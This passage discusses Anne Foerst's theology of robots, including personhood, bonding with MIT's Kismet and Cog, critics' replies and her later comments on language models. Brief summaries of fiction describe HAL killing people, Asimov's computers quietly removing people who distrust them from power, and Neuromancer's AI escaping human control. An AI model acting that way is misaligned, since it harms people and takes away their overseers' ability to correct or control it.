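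However, Tillich may not be much help with robots. In the same 1996 paper, Foerst described his distinction between a self and a thing, in which every technical object is only a thing. She thought he would say that AI researchers blur the distinction both when they hope that computers will come to resemble humans and when they analyse humans as mechanisms. Someone who counts Kismet as a person seems to blur it too. Also, the "Yes!" in Tillich's theology is addressed to humans, and Foerst herself extended it to machines.

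### A partner species

Foerst told Berkeley Groks that she liked to think of robots as "our future partner species". She said humans are desperately lonely, which is why they try to talk to chimpanzees and dolphins and search for intelligence on other planets. As a theologian, she traced this loneliness to our lost relationship with God, and she thought it made sense that we would try to build partners and friends. She expected it to go well because such robots would have to grow up among people.

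But Foerst thinks we are lonely because we have lost God, so it is unclear why a robot should be the remedy. Loneliness also makes people poor judges of the matter, since someone who badly wants company will be quick to find it in a machine.

Foerst thought the scientist in the Frankenstein story was at fault for leaving his creature alone. In her view, it became evil because it never had a chance to bond with anyone. The story therefore fitted her hopes, though people usually tell it as a warning against building such creatures. She pointed out to Dreifus that the only person who loved the creature was a blind man, who could not see what it looked like. "Where should the goodness come from when he never experienced it himself?" she asked. She saw the same pattern in HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which becomes sentient without anyone noticing and goes mad in isolation.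 Mary Shelley's novel supports her reading of Frankenstein, because the creature tells the scientist that misery made him a fiend.

Shelley's story works because readers believe that the creature suffers. If Kismet's builders had abandoned it, its drive for people would have risen, and its face would have changed from bored to sad. Breazeal intended the sad face to bring someone over to the robot, but she did not say that Kismet felt anything.

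### From bonding to personhood

People do bond with robots. Breazeal's studies were small and Foerst's account of her audiences is informal, but together with people's responses to ELIZA they leave little doubt that people bond even with very simple machines. These feelings don't settle whether people *ought* to count robots as persons. Foerst needs a reason to get from one to the other, and she offers several that do not fit together well.

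If having a role in a community's stories makes someone a person, as Foerst's definition holds, then bonding with something is almost enough to make it a person, because people tell stories about whatever they are attached to. But people also get attached to cars, as Montgomery objected. The definition also doesn't specify what kind of role counts. Victims of racist propaganda have a prominent role in the stories of the people who hate them, and that role does not protect them.

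The 2000 essay relies on acceptance instead: if a robot's friends regard it as a partner, it is hard to take that value away. This argument protects the robot but leaves out any human whom a community refuses to accept, and those were the people Foerst most wanted to defend. She can defend them by appealing to God's promise, which holds whether or not the community agrees. To extend the promise to robots, she calls it universal to all creation. That would include stones, so she adds that the creature must have "the appropriate degree of complexity". This looks like a test of ability, which she had rejected for humans.

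Her comparison with racism is more persuasive as a warning. People have often been certain that someone did not count, and they were wrong. But a racist ignores abundant evidence that his victims think and suffer as he does, and there was no such evidence about Kismet. Kismet was also designed to affect people as it did. In 2001, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues introduced sixty children to Kismet and another robot, Cog. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* calls the two robots "relational artifacts", meaning objects designed to appear to have states of mind that respond to people. A robot that does this well will win people's affection whether or not it has a mind.

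Foerst once told Dreifus that the builders should decide when a robot had become valuable in itself, because they know what is inside. But builders can get carried away too. Matthew Williamson, who built Cog's arms, taught the robot to touch whatever part of its body he had just touched, and the first time it worked he ran to fetch Foerst because it looked so eerily human. Still, he knew how the arm worked, and a startled builder can go back and check. But what the builders find no longer matters if a passive role in our stories is enough to make a robot a person.

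Foerst's most cautious claim, which she made to Glenn, is that thinking about robots can "possibly help us learn to tell inclusive stories" about one another. This does not require robots to be persons. Her later article, *The ethics of AI and robotics*, still listed the moral status of robots among the open ethical questions. The hope that robots will make us more generous to other people is reasonable, but someone would have to test it. Breazeal recorded that women felt guilty after scolding Kismet, but did not study whether they were kinder to people afterwards.

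## What reviewers and scholars made of the book

Foerst's critics mostly accepted that people who build robots can learn something about themselves, but they were less convinced by what she concluded from visitors' reactions to the machines.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought Foerst developed the theme of embodiment "quite effectively" but found her argument about persons "generally less persuasive", without explaining why. The reviewer enjoyed her stories about meeting the robots, disliked the academic jargon and expected some readers to want more concrete descriptions of the technology. Such descriptions matter to her argument because a reader who doesn't know that Kismet's "loneliness" was a number in a program can't judge how much the visitors' affection reveals about the robot.

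Montgomery illustrated his doubts about personhood with his first car, a 1976 El Camino that he loved and drove through high school and his military service. He entered it in a demolition derby, and when it burned, nobody accused him of neglect, let alone murder, though he joked that Foerst might have. He complained that she never defines bonding, on which so much of the book depends, except to treat it as a matter of emotion more than of humanlike abilities. He argued that people bond with so many things that bonding can't determine who belongs to a community, and shows only that we "humanize" whatever we bond with.

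Foerst's interview with Glenn suggests how she might have answered, although she was not discussing Montgomery there. She distinguished being a person from being human, whereas he uses the two words almost interchangeably, so she could deny that she was humanizing anything. She could also say that a person needs a place in a community's stories, and that only Montgomery was attached to the El Camino. But she told Glenn that a passive role was enough, and the car has one in a story that Montgomery tells in print. To exclude it, she would have to return to her condition from 2000 that a person must be like us, which Kismet would also fail. Montgomery's objection therefore seems right, at least against the definition she was using when the book came out.

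### Likeness or promise

The scholars who responded to Foerst's March 1998 paper were more interested in her reading of the image of God as a promise, which neither reviewer discussed. Gerhart, a professor of religious studies, and Russell, a physicist, thought her reading gave too little weight to the word "image".

They began with the robot, Cog, whose builders insisted that it needed a humanlike body to learn to behave like a human. They argued that if we are to God as Cog is to us, we too should have some real likeness to God, from which we could learn to behave as God does. Foerst stressed Cog's likeness to us but left out our likeness to God. They wrote that what remained was "rather like picking up a puppy at the pound".

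Gerhart and Russell also thought she had neglected the biblical text. A promise of a continuing relationship sounds like what theologians call a covenant, so her reading does not explain why Genesis speaks of an image. Genesis 1:26 uses two words. Scholars think the one translated "image" is an old term for an exact replica, and that a later writer added "likeness" to soften it. Gerhart and Russell pointed out that Foerst described Cog's engineering in detail but did not seem to have consulted biblical scholars. They also suspected her of inconsistency, because she wanted to avoid describing God as an object, yet claimed to know what God wants when she wrote that God "does not want to exist for us otherwise" than in the believer's affirmation.

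In her published reply, Foerst explored the parallel between God creating humans and humans building robots, although she still thought it did not help in talking to engineers who did not believe in God. She was delighted by the idea that God might have created humans to learn about God, much as the engineers built Cog to learn about humans. She also saw a darker possibility, that if we could become like God by interacting with God, we might threaten God, just as a humanlike robot might threaten us.

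Foerst's reply does not discuss the Hebrew words, but her position implies an answer, since a machine might one day share a real likeness and still could not undo a promise. Gerhart and Russell could fairly respond that a reading that is convenient for theologians may not be what Genesis means.

### Reich's request for a clearer idea of symbol

Reich, a research fellow in education at the University of Fribourg, agreed with much of the paper and wished the project "full success". His main difficulty was that Foerst gave the word "symbol" a "transcendent" meaning without explaining it. He offered three possibilities from the sociologist Thomas Luckmann: the word might refer to everyday things that are out of reach in space or time, to something we can never experience directly, such as another person's consciousness, or to something outside ordinary reality.

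Foerst answered that a shared commitment to a body of symbols opens up "levels of reality that are otherwise closed to us". She did not choose among Luckmann's meanings. The last would suit a theologian best, but she said that the Cog team had made the same kind of commitment, and its members would probably not have agreed that their robot pointed to anything beyond ordinary reality.

Reich also worried that the robot and the image of God were too far apart for engineers and theologians to find anything in common. He proposed an image of God closer to evolution, drawing on Genesis 2 and 3, where he saw God as experimenting and learning. He also took from Genesis 1 the idea that the earth and the waters have some autonomy. Foerst did not take this up, perhaps because she thinks the two stories can stand side by side without agreeing.

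Some of his questions about Cog also went unanswered. He pointed out that close relationships can transform a person, as when someone falls in love, or block their development, as abuse does, and he asked how they would affect Cog. He also asked whether Cog's design ruled out religious faith from the start. These were good questions, since the project hoped to raise Cog like a child. He thought the team should answer them in advance so that others could compare the project's promises with its results.

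### Fear, fascination and the holy

Gerhart and Russell also asked whether Foerst had any data for her claim that people feel both fascination and fear in front of Cog. They pointed out that audiences of *Star Wars* did not seem to be afraid of the robot R2-D2. This objection applies to the book as well. Foerst answered it only in a note, citing Turkle's research and her own informal observations.

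The historian of religion Robert Geraci returned to the dispute nine years later in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* (2007). He observed that Foerst repeats the claim in *God in the Machine* and still gives little evidence for it. He thought Brooks's own book supported it better. But Geraci did not consider the claim false, and he looked elsewhere for the missing support.

Geraci's argument depends on a comparison that Gerhart and Russell had made to embarrass Foerst. Rudolf Otto's *The Idea of the Holy* (1917) describes the experience of meeting God, which Otto called numinous, as a combination of dread and attraction. The dread, or *mysterium tremendum*, is a response to something "wholly other", which no human concept fits and whose majesty and energy make us feel like nothing. Geraci explains that this dread differs from the fear of a snarling dog. The attraction,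 or *fascinans*, arises because the same overwhelming being also offers love and salvation.

Gerhart and Russell complained that Foerst had moved this experience to the wrong place. In her account, people need only trust God's promise, while the robot fills them with awe. They called the result "a bleached theology and a romanticized robotology". Foerst mentioned Otto in neither her paper nor her reply.

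Geraci thought the resemblance was real and used science fiction to show it. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the hero sees a great machine as the god Moloch, to whom people sacrifice children, and a robot in the form of a woman attracts the citizens and leads them toward ruin. In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, computers run the world's economy for everyone's benefit and quietly remove from power the people who distrust them, which one character finds horrible and another wonderful. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* novels, an artificial intelligence escapes human control and splits into beings that take on the identities of Vodou gods and reward their worshippers. Geraci concluded that intelligent machines in Western fiction usually promise salvation and threaten destruction at once, and that R2-D2 is an exception.

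He did not claim that all science fiction fits this pattern, and he thought the responses were peculiarly Western. He also conceded an important difference from Otto: in these stories, the machines' promise never outweighs their danger.

### What stories can show about visitors

Geraci goes too far when he writes in his abstract that science fiction offers "empirical support" for Foerst's claim about the MIT robots. Novels and films show what a culture expects from intelligent machines, and a visitor might well have brought those expectations to Cog, but they are poor evidence of what the visitor then felt. A novelist needs danger to keep the plot moving and decides how the characters will react. The machines in these stories can also kill or rescue people, whereas Cog had no legs. A character running from a machine that is trying to kill him feels something closer to fear of the snarling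 dog than to Otto's awe.

Noreen Herzfeld, who trained in both theology and computer science, reached a different conclusion from some of the same films in her 2002 book *In Our Image*, which Weiss reviewed under the same title. Herzfeld thought that audiences fear machines that don't need a relationship with people and like those that form affectionate bonds, such as R2-D2 and Robby the Robot from *Forbidden Planet* (1956). Geraci lists Robby among the ambivalent machines, because the technology behind him wiped out the civilization that invented it. If Robby can be used as evidence of both comfort and dread, we can't learn from the films which of the two people feel in front of a robot.

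Sherry Turkle's account of meeting Cog, which Weiss quotes from her book *Life on the Screen*, is better evidence, because she was there. She went to the laboratory as a sceptic. Soon after she came in, Cog's head turned to follow her, and she was embarrassed to notice that this made her happy. She began to compete with another visitor for its attention. For years she had mentally put quotation marks around "creatures" when Brooks talked about his robots, but now she no longer did. She made clear that she left "shaken" by her own behaviour, not by anything Cog could do.

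Turkle's experience supports Foerst on fascination and partly on fear. Turkle does not describe Cog as frightening, but she was disturbed by how readily she had responded to it, and Foerst gave much the same explanation for her audiences' fear of Kismet. Writing in the London Review of Books (2006), Turkle called robots of this kind "the new uncanny", using Freud's term for something long familiar that has taken a strange form. She argued that they make people respond as they would in a real relationship by pushing "Darwinian" buttons, for example by making eye contact. On her account, the robots unsettle us because they are so much like what we know. Neither this nor Foerst's explanation resembles Otto's view that God terrifies us because he is unlike anything we know.

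The study of sixty children who met Kismet and Cog in 2001 also reports more affection than fear. Turkle and colleagues describe a five-year-old, Trisha, who backed into a corner when she first saw Kismet, but then came closer a step at a time, asked it, "Are you a nice robot?", and hugged it before she left. A six-year-old boy became angry when Kismet made no sense, told it to shut up and forced a toy caterpillar into its mouth. Many others sang to it or tried to teach it to speak. Brian Scassellati, Cog's chief developer, told the children who met Cog how it worked and let each of them control it, but they still treated it as alive.

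The researchers called this work exploratory, and two of the four had developed the robots. Even so, it is much closer to the data Gerhart and Russell had asked for than anything in Foerst's 1998 papers. The researchers drew three main themes from it, none of them fear: the children persisted in trying to communicate, treated the robots as humanlike, and resisted mechanical explanations. Time's *The Machine Nurturer* likewise reported that visitors were drawn to Kismet and that "people love it". There is now decent evidence that robots fascinate people, but the evidence that people fear them is still mostly Foerst's own observation of her audiences. Children meeting a robot one at a time may react differently from adults at a lecture.

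### Robots in God's place

Geraci thought that if robots really did resemble the holy, this would cause trouble for Foerst's theology. In the book and the interviews around it, God makes humans and humans make robots in a similar way, which puts robots at the end of a line that begins with God. But if people respond to robots as they respond to God, robots belong at the beginning, with God. He wrote that it would seem that "we are to God as we are to artificial intelligence". He took people's reaction to intelligent machines as a sign that they have in many respects raised the machines to divine status.

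The threat depends on the comparison with Otto, which the reports of people who met the robots do not support well. Even a perfect match would not settle the matter, because people can feel awe at things that are not divine. Foerst could also have answered him from Tillich, though this reply is inferred from her theology. Someone who worshipped a robot would be treating something limited as absolute, which is sin in Tillich's sense, and would confirm Foerst's view of human beings.

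The answer has a drawback, however, because Foerst hoped that robots would be partners for a lonely species. Weiss reports that Herzfeld calls it a form of idolatry to substitute a relationship with our own artifacts for our relationship with God. Like Foerst, Herzfeld understood the image of God as a relationship, but she concluded that computers lack the common ground with us that an authentic relationship requires. The relational reading of Genesis therefore does not by itself imply that robots can be persons, so Foerst also needed her claim that God's promise extends beyond humans.

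Geraci left the question of the image of God to theologians, but in a note he questioned Foerst's assumption that everyone intuitively feels that humans are more than machines. He wondered whether a Buddhist who regards the world as an illusion would feel this, or would mean the same thing by it. Foerst's symbolic approach partly defends her, since it asks only that people choose the story that fits their own experience, but if she relies on that defence, she can't present the intuition as universal.

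### Later scholarship and language models

Geraci cites the book again in *Religion among Robots* (2024), but only once, this time for the story that two AI researchers at MIT were descendants of Rabbi Loew and had each learned the same incantation for waking the golem of Prague. He does not discuss Foerst's theology, although he comes close to several of her positions. He warns that churches may lose members if they refuse to baptize robots that those members regard as family. He also compares denying religion to robots with how European colonizers called the Khoikhoi of southern Africa savages without religion when they wanted their land. Foerst had raised the question of baptism in 1999 and made a similar comparison with racism.

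Geraci and Foerst differ over what a machine would have to do. Geraci is writing about robots that equal humans, which he says may never exist, and he expects people to recognize them when the robots themselves ask to join religious communities. Foerst did not require her robots to ask for anything. Geraci's standard is harder to meet, and it avoids Montgomery's objection because cars do not ask to join religious communities.

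Foerst has also spoken about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In November 2023 she discussed them at the University of Rochester with representatives of Judaism, Christianity and Islam, according to St. Bonaventure University's *Foerst part of interfaith panel on ChatGPT and other LLMs* (2023). A year later about a hundred people heard her lecture on the models' theological implications. St. Bonaventure University's *Foerst gives lecture, meets with students at Butler University* (2024) lists her topics as how the models work, the ethical concerns, and how they challenge our understanding of ourselves.

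Barreto reports what Foerst said about language models in a lecture to church leaders in April 2024. Foerst reminded her audience that the models have no bodies and do not reflect on themselves, and said they would not achieve human consciousness. If they think at all, she said, they think in numbers, not in language. She also said that nobody knows why a model responds to a prompt as it does, and that tuning one is "more of an art than a science". She described the models as a mirror of humanity's racist and sexist language, and urged the churches to speak about the dangers because they have the moral authority.

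Her remarks about bodies fit the book's theme of embodiment. Her prediction about consciousness is more surprising, because in 1998 she had warned theologians against basing their arguments on what machines will never do. She also suggested that year that a robot that seems to have a mind of its own threatens our sense of being special more than a "disembodied, intelligent database" does. Language models have no bodies either, yet by 2024 she was lecturing on how they challenge our view of ourselves.

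The lecture is harder to reconcile with her definition of a person, which requires neither a body nor consciousness. By that definition, a chatbot that someone confides in every day has at least as good a claim to personhood as Kismet. Barreto reports no discussion of whether a language model could be a person, and the heading that calls such models an "it" and not a "who" may be Barreto's own wording. Foerst did talk about dependence, saying the trouble starts "if I think I need ChatGPT to the exclusion of human interaction."
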